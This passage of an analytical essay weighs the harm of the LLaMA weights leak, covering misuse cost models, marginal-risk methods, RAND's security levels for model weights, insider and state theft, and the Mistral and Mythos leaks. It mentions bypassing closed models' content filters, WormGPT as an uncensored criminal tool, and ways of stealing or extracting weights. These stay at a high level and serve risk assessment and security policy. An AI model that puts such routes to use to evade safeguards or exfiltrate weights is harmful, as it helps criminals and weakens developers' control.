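
If checking is four times as fast as writing, a model's draft costs one cent and half the drafts are usable, a post costs 24 cents, or 45% less than one written by hand. Musser ran his cost model with 10,000 random sets of assumptions and found that, on average, a language model starts to save money when about a quarter of its drafts are usable. A highly reliable model could cut writing costs by up to 70%. If at least three quarters of the drafts were usable, a campaign of ten million posts could save more than $3 million. He estimated that Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey were each linked to accounts that had together posted more than ten million times on Twitter before December 2021.

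This weakens Lazar's point less than it may seem to. Three million dollars is not much for a government, and Musser notes that maintaining fake accounts often costs more than writing the posts. If writing makes up a fifth of a campaign's costs, cutting writing costs by 70% saves only 14% overall.

His analysis of monitoring bears more directly on the leak. A company that offers a model through an API can look for propagandists and close their accounts, which slows them down, but they will leave once it is cheaper to use an open model. With the same round numbers, if 90% of the API model's drafts are usable but only 50% of the best open model's are, switching costs about 11 cents more per post. The company can therefore impose costs of up to about $1.07 million on a campaign of ten million posts before the propagandist leaves. If a better model leaks, with 81% of its drafts usable, the limit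 falls to about $150,000. Nobody measured GPT-J and LLaMA in this way, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism. But a leak can also weaken the controls on closed models, which Narayanan and Kapoor did not consider.

The work of writing may matter more for spam than for propaganda. In *The Future of Comments is Lies, I Guess*, aphyr, a blogger who has moderated online discussions since about 2004, points out that spam takes work to produce, and that spammers do this work because each message has a small chance of succeeding. He has recently spent more time fighting comment spam and is "pretty sure" that language models are responsible. This is one moderator's suspicion, but language models could plausibly increase spam by reducing the work of producing it.

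In a note at the end of the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that a personalised conversation can persuade people much better than a single untargeted message, and that this ability was probably more dangerous than cheap messages, for both disinformation and fraud. The argument that text is already cheap does not cover the case they considered worst, because a fraudster who writes to one victim for weeks spends a lot of labour on text.

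### Presser, Willison and Biderman

Presser told The Verge that it is hard to use a language model for evil because it takes "talent, dedication, and time", which bad actors tend not to have. This was the main reason for his optimism, but he also described how they might do it anyway, by connecting a model to a phone and having it call grandmothers to trick them into revealing their bank details. Some people fight phone scams by keeping the scammer talking so that he has less time to rob others, but Presser pointed out that a program could call people all day, every day.

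This example undermines his argument. Automation saves the time that criminals were supposed to lack, and one talented person can build a tool and sell it to the rest. Presser still expected the gains, such as a personal tutor for every child, to outweigh the harm by at least ten to one. He based this on a comparison with the telephone and the internet, and did not try to estimate the gains or the harm.

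About a week after the leak, Simon Willison, a programmer who co-created the web framework Django, was running the two smaller LLaMA models on his own laptop, which both excited and worried him. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) listed spam, automated romance scams, hate speech, disinformation and automated radicalisation as real dangers, and said he worried a lot about the last one. He wrote that companies such as OpenAI had provided a "thin layer of defence" by controlling how people used their models, and that this was now gone.

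A month later Willison (2023), in *Thoughts on AI safety*, wrote that most of the critics' arguments felt "entirely correct" to him, apart from the science-fiction ones. He still leaned towards open models, because they made him more productive and he did not want a few giant companies to control the technology, but he also asked, "What if I'm wrong?" Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, thought that people had exaggerated the harm, so widespread misuse would refute their argument. Willison expected real harm and hoped the benefits would be larger, so widespread misuse would only make him less confident.

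Biderman criticised the leaker, telling The Verge that people who ignore the terms on which others share technology will create "a more adversarial relationship between the public and researchers". That harm can occur even if no criminal uses the weights. If companies share less as a result, most of the people who lose access will have kept to the licence. Meta did not react this way and went on to publish Llama 2. But other companies may have decided against sharing a model that spring without the public hearing about it. People who assess the leak's harm rarely count research that became impossible because a company had stopped trusting researchers.

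### Waiting for reports

Narayanan and Kapoor proposed a test of their view. If reports of malicious misuse were still "conspicuously absent in the next few months", they wrote, "that should make us rethink the risk". They deserve credit for committing in advance to pay attention to the evidence, but the test has several problems.

They did not say what would count as a report. They had already excluded researchers' demonstrations, but an advertisement on a crime forum is still very different evidence from an actual victim. They were more specific in a later note about malware, after the software engineer Grady Booch had pointed to criminals who were experimenting with ChatGPT. They said it would count against open models if criminals used generated malware in real attacks, or if open models enabled more of this than ChatGPT already did. This standard is sensible but difficult to apply. Even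 an investigator who knows that a phishing email is machine-written usually can't tell which model wrote it, and so can't say whether the leak made it possible.

It is also unclear who would detect the misuse. A company with an API can search its records, but nobody has records of what a model does on a stranger's computer. Narayanan and Kapoor asked companies that host language models to publish audits of how people abuse them, which was good advice but doesn't help with models that people run at home. Their colleague Matt Salganik asked whether malicious users might be harder to spot than cheating students. Wildlife biologists correct for the same problem by giving extra weight to species that are hard to see.

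The answer was that this was possible but implausible. Software that recognises generated text is often wrong about a single piece but much more accurate on a large collection, and a propagandist who worked hard to evade it might find it cheaper to write the text by hand. This is a good reply about propaganda on public platforms, as long as the platforms look for it and publish what they find. It is much less convincing about private messages, because outsiders do not see those in bulk and a victim has no particular reason to suspect a machine.

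The lack of reports is reassuring only to the extent that real misuse would probably have been reported. Suppose you initially put the chance of serious misuse at 50%. If such misuse had an 80% chance of leading to a public report within the period, hearing nothing should lower your estimate to about 17%. If the chance of a report was 20%, your estimate should fall only to about 44%.

A few months may also be too short to judge the harm. LLaMA took some skill to set up and could not hold a conversation without fine-tuning. Presser thought somebody would manage that fine-tuning within two years at most. GPT-J had been public for about two years before a criminal product based on it attracted attention. In August 2023, five months after the essay, Krebs on Security (2023) interviewed the main developer of WormGPT, a chatbot he had advertised on a hacking forum for "all sorts of illegal stuff".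 He said WormGPT had run on GPT-J since the chatbot's launch and had about 200 paying customers.

So GPT-J soon lost the clean record that Narayanan and Kapoor had cited. But WormGPT's developer gave them some support, perhaps unintentionally, by admitting that the tool was no different from any other uncensored model or from ChatGPT with its safeguards bypassed. If he was right, his customers could have got the same help elsewhere, and GPT-J's weights had added little.

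The test is least useful for rare and severe harms. Scams happen every day, so a few months without any sign of machine-written ones would be informative. But if a leaked model made possible a disaster expected about once in twenty years, the chance of seeing no such disaster in the first four months would be about 98%, compared with 100% if the model were harmless. We would learn almost nothing from waiting, and nobody could withdraw the weights if the disaster happened.

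### Marginal risk

A year after the leak, Narayanan and Kapoor helped turn their argument into a general method. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) defines the marginal risk of open weights as the extent to which they increase harm from intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. An open model that provides biological information adds little risk if the same information is on Wikipedia. The paper's 25 authors include Lazar, Biderman and Meta's Joelle Pineau. They have quite different interests, but few of them wanted tighter control of weights.

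The paper is about models whose weights are widely available. It covers LLaMA too, since the leak had in effect made its weights public. Their method has six steps, and an analyst goes through all of them for one kind of misuse at a time. For the automated romance scams that Willison feared, and for LLaMA as it was in March 2023, the result is roughly this:

1. Identify the threat and who is behind it. Here it is a small criminal group that can rent a GPU and wants to carry on hundreds of conversations at once. A government spreading propaganda would need a separate analysis.
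2. Describe the risk that exists without the open model. Criminals already ran romance scams by hand, and they could download GPT-J. They could also use ChatGPT, and Daniel Kang and other researchers had shown how to get around the content filters of closed models.
3. Describe the existing defences. Email filters can catch a suspicious message whether a person or a program wrote it. Platforms can remove fake profiles, and a company with an API can close accounts.
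4. Look for evidence that the open model adds risk. LLaMA wrote better than GPT-J. Unlike ChatGPT, it did not refuse requests and its developer could not see what people did with it, but it was also much worse at conversation until somebody fine-tuned it. Nobody had documented a scam that used it.
5. Ask how easily people could defend themselves against the added risk. Meta could not correct or withdraw the weights, so the platforms and the targets would have to do the work. Better filters, some of them built with language models, could help.
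6. State the assumptions. A low estimate assumes that fine-tuning LLaMA for conversation would stay difficult and that criminals could not sustain a convincing relationship by machine.

This suggests that the marginal risk was small at first and likely to grow, because even Presser expected somebody to solve the fine-tuning problem soon. But there is very little evidence for or against the fourth step. Kapoor and colleagues found the same gap throughout the literature, judging six of the seven earlier misuse studies they examined to be incomplete. Seger and colleagues, for example, warned that open models could help people write malware, but did not compare this with the help available from closed models or the internet. Musser did not examine whether propaganda works or what it costs to distribute. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong.

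They also worked through two cases and reached opposite results. They judged the marginal risk low for tools that find flaws in software, because attackers had used automated tools for years, defenders could use the same models to find and fix the flaws first, and nobody had shown that criminals were succeeding with open models. When they gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 code with a known flaw, both found it.

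They found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people. Someone could fine-tune an open image model on a particular person, and others with no expertise could then use the result. The models ran on ordinary laptops and even phones, there were already many victims, and no developer could take the models back. This is the best evidence that open weights can do serious harm within a couple of years. It shows that the little-harm reading can't be true of open models in general, though it may still be true of a text model like LLaMA.

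The image case also complicates Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that controlling the supply of misinformation is brittle compared with helping people to defend themselves. Kapoor and colleagues agree that nobody can stop image models from spreading, and would target the specialised versions and the images instead, but they doubt that the available defences will be enough. Defence is more promising in cybersecurity, where the defenders are often professionals with good tools. Microsoft (2026) relies on this in an open letter defending open-weight models, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that closed models can also be breached or misused. This is a good argument for companies with a security team, but it offers less to a lonely person targeted by a romance scam.

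### A baseline that keeps rising

Companies and governments now commonly think about releases in terms of marginal risk. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, included a section on marginal risks and benefits in its report on open weights. But critics worry about developers applying the concept to one model after another, each more capable than the last.

How harmful leaked weights seem depends heavily on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 paper, separates comparisons with a world without modern AI systems from comparisons with the most dangerous models already available. Narayanan and Kapoor made the second kind of comparison when they compared LLaMA with GPT-J. Suppose each new open model increases the risk of some misuse by 10% over the previous one, and everybody considers 10% negligible. After ten releases, the risk is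 about 2.6 times as high as it was at the start, although nobody approved an increase of that size.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and recommends that companies or regulators first set a stable limit on the risk they will tolerate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and calls comparing each open release with the last "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), organisations still lack a common baseline.

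Developers have practical reasons to compare their models with those already available. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI's researchers tested the company's open-weight model gpt-oss against DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3, among others. They gave more weight to the difference than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because the company could do little about the model once it was released. But companies can also use such comparisons as an excuse for weaker safeguards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes that some companies' safety policies allow them to lower their safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

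A good reply to the critics is that without a baseline, we would blame every new model for harm people were already doing, and governments would restrict models without making anybody safer. The *International AI Safety Report* accepts this, and adds that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. Marginal risk is also the right way to judge the damage done by the LLaMA leak, because criminals would still have had GPT-J and ChatGPT without it. But anyone deciding whether to publish a much more capable model also needs to know the total risk, which LLaMA's record cannot show.

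OpenAI had a similar experience with GPT-2. It feared disinformation but found no evidence of misuse during the model's staged release. This was reassuring about GPT-2, but it is weak evidence about the risks of a model that can find software flaws on its own. Kapoor and colleagues say that marginal risk will change as models and defences improve, and that their method does not account for unforeseen dangers.

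Developers could reduce this uncertainty by testing models before they publish the weights, but few do so thoroughly. A RAND review, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), examined 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one met all four of its proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools, a comparison Kapoor and colleagues had asked for two years earlier. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) finds it still unclear how much risk open-weight models add to that of closed ones.

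## The reading that the leak says little about theft by a state

The LLaMA weights leaked when somebody published a copy that Meta had sent to an approved recipient. Governments and security specialists worry more about theft, in which somebody breaks into a developer's computers or uses an insider to take weights that the developer never shared with the thief. They most fear theft by foreign intelligence services, and the LLaMA leak may have almost no bearing on that. People who cite the leak as proof that access restrictions fail, or that leaked weights do little harm, are treating it as a typical case of a developer losing control of a model.

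The case for this view rests on how security specialists classify attackers. In April 2024 Jeffrey Ladish, who had called the release of LLaMA a terrible idea a year earlier, discussed both subjects with the podcast host Filan, in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*. Ladish directs Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do for attackers, and had helped to build the security team at Anthropic. He put the leak down to the number of people Meta had trusted, but when he turned to states, he talked about how much they are willing to spend on a target. The argument for keeping the two apart goes roughly like this:

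1. Meta sent the weights to the people it approved, so nobody had to get past a defence.
2. A state would mainly want weights that a developer shares with nobody, and it has ways of getting them that hobbyists lack.
3. A state would keep a stolen model to itself, so the public would see neither copies spreading nor any obvious harm.
4. So we learn little from LLaMA about how easily a state could steal a closed model, or about what would happen next.

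### No defence to get past

As far as anyone knows, nobody broke through any security to get LLaMA's weights, which came from a copy that Meta had handed out. The leak showed that at least one recipient, or somebody close to one, would break the licence within a week, but it did not show whether an intruder could have reached the copies Meta kept for itself.

No state had a reason to steal LLaMA, because an intelligence service could have asked someone with a university address to fill in Meta's access request form, or waited a week for the torrent. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a study of how AI companies could protect their models from thieves, excludes models that are already public because there is no longer any point in guarding particular copies of them.

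The models worth stealing are the ones that stay on a developer's servers, and they are unusually valuable to a thief. Ladish compared them with the plans for the F-35 fighter, which he said the Chinese had stolen. Those plans were useful, but building the aircraft also takes a lot of unwritten know-how, whereas a thief who has a model's weights can run the model almost immediately. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while generating a thousand word fragments with a trained model costs less than half a cent.

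### What a state can do that a hobbyist can't

RAND listed 38 ways of obtaining a developer's weights, from guessing passwords to sending in soldiers. It interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and staff of the leading AI companies, and with their help scored how feasible each method would be for five classes of attacker. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with ordinary security. RAND rated eight of the methods as probably infeasible for hobbyists, criminals and insiders but feasible for states.

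States also have more resources than criminals, including more zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about and the most valuable tool for breaking into a well-maintained computer. RAND found zero-days on sale for between $10,000 and $2.5 million each, so a rich criminal can buy one or two. Chinese law requires people who discover such flaws to tell the state before they tell the company responsible, which should give the government a steady supply. A company can withstand an attacker with two zero-days by using several layers of protection and software that watches for intruders, but an attacker with 50 can break the monitoring software too.

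But that leaves up to 30 methods that a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee might also manage, and states use those as well. RAND cites a finding by Google Cloud that state hackers regularly get in through weak passwords. It also describes Lapsus$, a loose group whose members included teenagers, which stole sensitive information from Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung, largely by tricking employees and hijacking their phone numbers. Ladish compared states with the same group and told Filan that it was much less capable than most of them.

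A few ways of stealing a model do not require breaking in. Researchers have recovered part of the weights of several OpenAI models by sending ordinary API requests and analysing the answers. An attacker can also train a new model to imitate the original's answers, which is known as distillation. RAND's experts disagreed about how feasible it is to extract a whole model through its API, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible. So offering a model only through an API prevents the kind of leak LLaMA suffered, but may not fully protect the model against a patient thief.

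### Why a theft might never come to light

The LLaMA leak became widely known because llamanon wanted people to have the weights, but a spy would try to keep a theft secret. RAND reports that the most persistent hacking groups usually stay inside a network for years before anybody discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the most elaborate state attacks they knew about had never become public. Counting only the public attacks therefore underestimates how often they happen.

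Ladish told Filan that this had bothered him when he worked in security. An engineer who keeps a website running can measure its uptime, but someone who keeps intruders out may see no break-ins because the defences work, because nobody has tried, or because the intruders were too skilled to be noticed. He pointed to leaked documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA) that named organisations it had hacked. Many of those break-ins had not been publicly disclosed at the time, so many of the victims apparently did not know about them.

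Hearing nothing about a theft is only weak evidence that none happened. According to an earlier RAND study, the median time between someone discovering a zero-day and an outsider discovering the same flaw is five years. If thefts of weights came to light at a steady rate with the same median, about 13% would come out within a year and 34% within three years. Someone who started with a 50% chance that a state had stolen a particular model three years ago, and had heard nothing since, should lower that only to about 40%. Stolen weights and software flaws are different, so the numbers are only an illustration, but the experts' remarks suggest that state thefts come to light even less often.

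A thief who sold a service based on a stolen model would still risk being found out. Ladish thought, without being very confident, that outsiders could recognise GPT-4's weights behind a rival product even after fine-tuning. Intelligence services also lose their own secrets. RAND's examples include the Vault 7 leak, which exposed the CIA's tools for breaking into phones, routers and web browsers. A stolen model could leak from a state in the same way, and the public would then have it but might not know where it came from.

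Watching for harm, as Narayanan and Kapoor proposed to do with open models, would not help much either. An intelligence service would be more likely to use a stolen model for its own research or hacking than for scams whose victims might complain. Ladish worried most about a thief who used what it stole to build a more powerful system and was less careful with it than the original developer. He thought the source code, which contains the instructions for training the model, was probably even more important than the weights for building such a system. The code is also much harder to protect, since it is a far smaller file and more employees need to read it.

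The LLaMA leak was not a theft, so it does not contradict the statement that nobody has publicly confirmed a theft of model weights. That statement could also be true if several thefts had succeeded, because a theft can go unnoticed or never be confirmed in public. A company may stay quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors, and a government may not want the thief to know that it has noticed.

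### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts attacks by what it calls operational capacity, from OC1 (amateurs) to OC5 (the most capable states at their most determined). It defines five matching security levels, so that a system at security level 3 (SL3) can probably withstand attacks up to OC3. For each level it lists the measures it considers the minimum.

| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Some of the measures RAND lists |
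|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Staff keep sensitive data on company systems; the company encrypts the weights and logs who opens them |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops; the company controls or hunts down stray copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Authorised staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying them difficult |
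| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave; there are four independent layers of security |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights not in everyday use sit on a completely isolated network; there are eight independent layers |

RAND says that leading states can carry out OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but OC5 covers only the handful they care about most. Because the categories describe operations rather than organisations, an attack by the same intelligence service could fall into either one, depending on how badly the service wants a particular model. RAND also assumes that the thief is a foreign state. A developer whose own government spies on or raids companies at home will find its weights much harder to protect.

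The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should involve, but the upper levels are less certain. Some experts thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND concluded that nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, that some of the necessary equipment did not exist yet, and that developers would probably need help from the national security community. The levels can also go out of date, because a measure that stops a criminal gang today may not stop it once it has better tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that, according to AI companies' own security analyses, state-associated groups already use AI tools in their cyber operations.

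### A gated download on this scale

Applying these measures to Meta's release is a straightforward inference. Even SL1 requires staff to keep sensitive data inside the company, whereas Meta emailed download links to people outside it. At SL2, the weights must never become "an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system", which describes what Meta's download script produced on each recipient's computer. At SL3, even authorised users may not read the weights directly, because anyone who can read them can copy them, but Meta's recipients needed to read them for the research Meta had in mind.

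The copies that Meta gave away were below SL1, however well it guarded its own. RAND warns that a single less secure copy can undo an otherwise comprehensive security system. One of its examples is an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs who kept the personal records of 17.5 million people on a laptop, which was stolen. A gated download gives every recipient a less secure copy.

RAND does not rule out running a model outside its developer's premises, since one of the five settings it considers is a separate organisation running the model on its own machines. The main concern is whether that organisation can read the weights. Confidential computing, which protects data while a program is using it, might in principle let a partner run a model without being able to copy it. RAND lists it at SL4, and in mid-2024 considered it promising but not ready for production.

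A simpler measure limits how fast data can leave the machine that holds the weights. RAND gives the example of a server that lets researchers run any code but sends out no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, copying the full 235-gigabyte LLaMA download, which took Presser under 20 minutes, would take about 67 years.

The method works much less well for small models. RAND advises developers to assume that a thief will store each weight in four bits, a quarter of the space LLaMA's files used, because a model compressed this much still performs decently. The smallest LLaMA would then take up about 3.4 gigabytes, which a thief could get out in under a year. The most advanced models take up a terabyte or more, so they are easier to protect with this method than the models Meta released.

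### What the leak implies about stronger attackers

The introduction to RAND's study of theft says there is "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of someone irreversibly leaking one of the most capable models of its time, and a footnote cites press reports about LLaMA and about a model from the French company Mistral. This seems at odds with the view that the LLaMA leak has little to do with theft.

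But RAND uses the leak only to show that a model can get out and that nobody can then get it back, which is true however the weights escape. Its evidence about what attackers can do comes from other cases, including break-ins at Google, Microsoft, US intelligence agencies and the Iranian nuclear programme. Those break-ins are much better guides to what a state might do to an AI company, because the victims were trying to keep the attackers out.

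RAND defines its categories of attacker so that each includes the abilities of those below it. If a hobbyist can get hold of a model, so can a criminal gang or a state, so nobody should expect a gated download with many recipients to keep a model from a foreign government. The reverse does not follow. If a model never appears on 4chan, that shows only that it is out of reach of the kind of people who post there. OpenAI prevented GPT-3 from leaking by keeping it behind an API, but people who contrast it with LLaMA to argue that closed models are safe from states make the same mistake as those who cite LLaMA to argue that they are not.

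### Insiders and partners

Leaks and thefts are hardest to tell apart when an insider is involved. An intelligence service does not need to break into a company if an employee will hand over the files, and that employee is behaving much like a LLaMA recipient who broke the licence. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2, a level not designed to stop them.

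RAND's account of how spies recruit people makes the resemblance closer. A recruiter can bribe or threaten an employee, but often doesn't need to, and he can hide that he works for a government. He can choose a story that suits the target, such as claiming to share an employee's belief that the company should be more open. In 2023, a recruiter would have been well disguised as one of the hobbyists who wanted LLaMA. An employee who would never spy for a foreign power might well send a file to a stranger who said he wanted to free it from a corporation.

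Hackers can also get in through an organization's business partners. Hackers got into the US retailer Target through its heating and ventilation contractor, and into the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on US government staff, with a subcontractor's login. An approved LLaMA recipient was a far easier way in than either contractor, because the recipient already had the weights.

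The leak does tell us something about theft, because some people who are given a complete copy of a model will pass it on, and a state can look for them. But a closed developer's employees differ from the people who applied to Meta for LLaMA in ways that should matter. The company interviews its employees, pays them and can monitor what they do, and they risk losing their careers or going to prison. Meta's applicants had filled in a form, and most of them risked little beyond Meta's displeasure and perhaps a lawsuit.

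A developer can also limit copies of the weights to very few employees. At SL3, RAND would allow no more than 100 people to run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits output. Up to 50 could work with them freely on an isolated network, and only 20 could make copies, each requiring approval from several people, including a senior executive. If each of those 20 had a 0.1% chance of passing the weights on, the chance of losing them this way would be about 2%, compared with over 99% for 5,000 equally reliable recipients. Some of RAND's experts wanted to cut the number of people with any access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

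### Whether careless sharing means careless security

Another objection is that a company that shares its models carelessly probably guards its secrets carelessly too. Meta's handling of LLaMA somewhat supports this. Its download links worked for anyone, and Meta took two days to disable the one in the torrent.

Ladish told Filan that the leak was "pretty predictable" once Meta had given thousands of researchers access. He thought Meta probably knew this and went ahead anyway. If so, Meta had judged that LLaMA was not worth protecting very hard. Meta is still responsible for that decision, but it concerned one model and need not reflect how the company protects its passwords or unreleased work. A state trying to steal those would learn little from the leak.

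Meta's delay in disabling the address is harder to explain, since the company gained nothing by leaving it open, but the delay is still weak evidence about Meta's security. The files were already public, so closing the link may not have seemed urgent in the middle of a crisis. Hiring outsiders to attack a company's systems is a better test of its security, and RAND recommends this from SL2 upwards.

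### How secure the closed developers were in 2024

Ladish told Filan that, from talking to people in the industry, he thought the leading AI companies were somewhere between SL2 and SL3 on an interim version of RAND's scale. He thought they could probably fend off most opportunistic attacks and many criminal groups, but some criminals might still get in. He said they were very far from being able to keep out the most capable states, which he thought were already targeting them or soon would be.

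He did not think the companies were lazy. Anthropic's security team had grown to 30 people from two when he joined, and he expected the company to reach SL3 that year. He was judging his own former team, but he was critical of the industry as a whole, and he could not name any organisation that was clearly at SL5, even among intelligence agencies and defence contractors.

The companies also had little reason to go further. Strong security makes work slow and unpleasant, and star researchers who can earn millions anywhere are unlikely to move to a guarded compound in the desert. Ladish thought a company like OpenAI would survive the theft of its weights, because it would still have its engineers and would soon train a better model. A theft might harm the public more than the company, so the company would tend to spend too little on preventing one. None of this applied to LLaMA, which Meta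 was giving away.

This was one well-placed person's impression, and it is now two and a half years old. Ladish stressed how little anyone outside government knows about what states can do. He had a two-page list of targets that Chinese state hackers were publicly known to have compromised in 2023, but didn't know how much longer the full list would be. But RAND reached a similar conclusion from its interviews, finding that the products and practices then available could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state.

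### Zuckerberg's argument from theft

In a public letter in July 2024 explaining why Meta publishes its models, Mark Zuckerberg rejected calls for American companies to close their models to keep them from China, saying this "will not work". He wrote that America's adversaries were "great at espionage", that stealing a model that fits on a thumb drive was relatively easy, and that most technology companies were far from making it harder. According to the summary in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*, he thought closed models would instead put America's allies and smaller organisations at a disadvantage. The blogger Hasnain copied out the passage in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* and recorded two reactions, first "yikes" and then "this makes sense".

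Both reactions are fair. Zuckerberg's description of the industry matches what Ladish had said three months earlier and what RAND had found that spring. A company between SL2 and SL3 can't expect to keep its weights from a state determined to steal them. If the theft stayed secret, Americans might also think they still had a lead when they had already lost it, while their own universities and start-ups went without the model.

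The thumb drive example is less convincing. LLaMA would just about have fitted on one, but RAND expected leading models to take up terabytes and to keep growing. More importantly, an employee can carry weights out on a drive only if the company lets employees copy them onto one. From SL2, RAND's measures prevent this by requiring the weights to stay on servers, and at SL3 the company also disables USB ports for unapproved devices. Zuckerberg was describing a company with poor security, which the company could improve.

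The conclusion is also stronger than the evidence supports, because a state that could steal this model will not necessarily do so. Ladish thought the most capable states could hack almost anything if they spent enough, but had to choose their targets. He estimated that a zero-day for Google's Chrome browser cost perhaps a million dollars, and each use risks Google noticing and fixing the flaw. RAND points out that states that already have the tools pay less than this for each attack. But if a company moved from SL2 to SL4, a state would still have to make stealing that company's model one of a handful of top priorities, and most models would not be worth that.

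Publishing a model also gives it to everyone, including people who could never have stolen it. A closed developer at SL3 would likely keep its weights from hobbyists, crime syndicates, terrorist groups and its own disgruntled staff, but would probably lose them to a determined state. Whether closing the model is worthwhile depends on whom the developer fears. The people likely to run romance scams or make fake images are those SL3 keeps out, so it hardly matters for these harms that a foreign intelligence service might also have a copy. SL3 is close to useless in military competition between the United States and China, and Zuckerberg's argument is strongest there.

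Stealing a model's weights also gives a competitor less than Meta's releases do. Ladish doubted that someone who stole GPT-4's weights could easily train the next model, because that would take the source code and a lot of engineering skill as well. The thief would have to steal each new version and risk getting caught each time. When a developer publishes each version with a paper explaining how it made the model, as Meta did with LLaMA, competitors get the updates for free.

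Zuckerberg later became more cautious. Fortune (2025) quoted him in July 2025 as saying that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". Such care would not stop adversaries if they were going to steal every important model anyway, so it makes sense only if closing a model keeps it from somebody dangerous. His 2024 letter had passed over this point.

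By August 2026 Zuckerberg was again arguing for openness, mainly on other grounds. Reuters reported that he wanted lower barriers for open models in the United States so they could compete with Chinese ones, and that he rejected the idea that extreme concentration was the only safe path. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he saw a single entity with too much control as the biggest risk from AI. This argument does not depend on theft and would still apply if every developer reached SL5. It might even be stronger then, because a company whose models nobody could steal would have more control over them than any company has now.

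## Do limited releases usually leak, and can the leaker be found?

Matt Salganik, a colleague of Narayanan and Kapoor, asked them whether a model had ever leaked before and why anybody would leak one. In his replies below the AI as Normal Technology essay, Narayanan discussed the motives but not past leaks. There was little history of leaks in March 2023. Since then, there has been one more clear leak of weights, from the French company Mistral. In a separate incident, outsiders used an Anthropic model without permission.

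We can't tell from two leaks how often limited releases fail, because we don't know how many limited releases there have been. Reporters write about the ones that leak, but a company that lends a model to a few customers without trouble has no reason to announce it, so outsiders may never learn of the release. Two leaks out of ten releases would be a rate of 20%, while two out of 200 would be 1%. The known cases are more useful for showing which kinds of release fail, and how.

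### Mistral's miqu

Around 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev posted the files of a 70-billion-parameter model, miqu-1-70b, on Hugging Face. The same day somebody, possibly the same person, posted a link on 4chan. According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, the prompt format given on the model's page was the one Mistral's models use, so users soon suspected that the model came from Mistral. One researcher wondered whether the name was short for "Mistral quantized". Quantising a model means storing each weight in fewer bits, which lets it run on a smaller computer with some loss of quality.

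A few days later Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed the guess on X. He wrote that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of an old model. Mistral had built the model on Llama 2 so that it could start working quickly with a few selected customers, and had finished the main training on the day it released Mistral 7B in late September 2023. The model therefore stayed private for about four months at most, though Mensch did not say when the customers received their copies.

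Mistral had been much more selective than Meta, sharing the model with only a few customers, and it still lost control of it. Each customer was a company, and any employee who could open the file could also copy it. Mistral presumably hadn't chosen those employees. Five customers with 20 such employees each would make 100 possible leakers.

Mistral lost less than Meta did, because the leaked miqu files held a compressed copy of its weights, while Meta had sent out its weights uncompressed. In *Might consider attribution*, a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, one user wrote that Mistral had given its partners only a compressed version. Others begged Mensch to publish the original 16-bit weights. People had already converted the leaked files back to 16 bits several times, but as one of them pointed out, this doesn't restore the lost precision. So a developer that has to hand out copies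 can keep the best version for itself, as long as a slightly worse one is good enough for its partners' work.

The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that the compressed copy equalled or beat Mixtral, the strongest model Mistral had published, in most of the first tests by users. These were quick tests by excited people, and they may have made it look better than it was.

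### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would let a small group of organisations use Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered dangerously good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to help companies such as Apple and Microsoft fix their software before such models became common. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

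Bloomberg's report that unauthorised users accessed Anthropic's Mythos model depends heavily on one anonymous person. That person provided screenshots and a live demonstration of the model, according to a passage of the report reprinted in Daring Fireball's *Unauthorized Users in Discord Group Had Weekslong Access* (2026). Anthropic neither confirmed nor denied the claim in a statement carried by Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos AI model accessed by unauthorised users, Bloomberg News reports*, but said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

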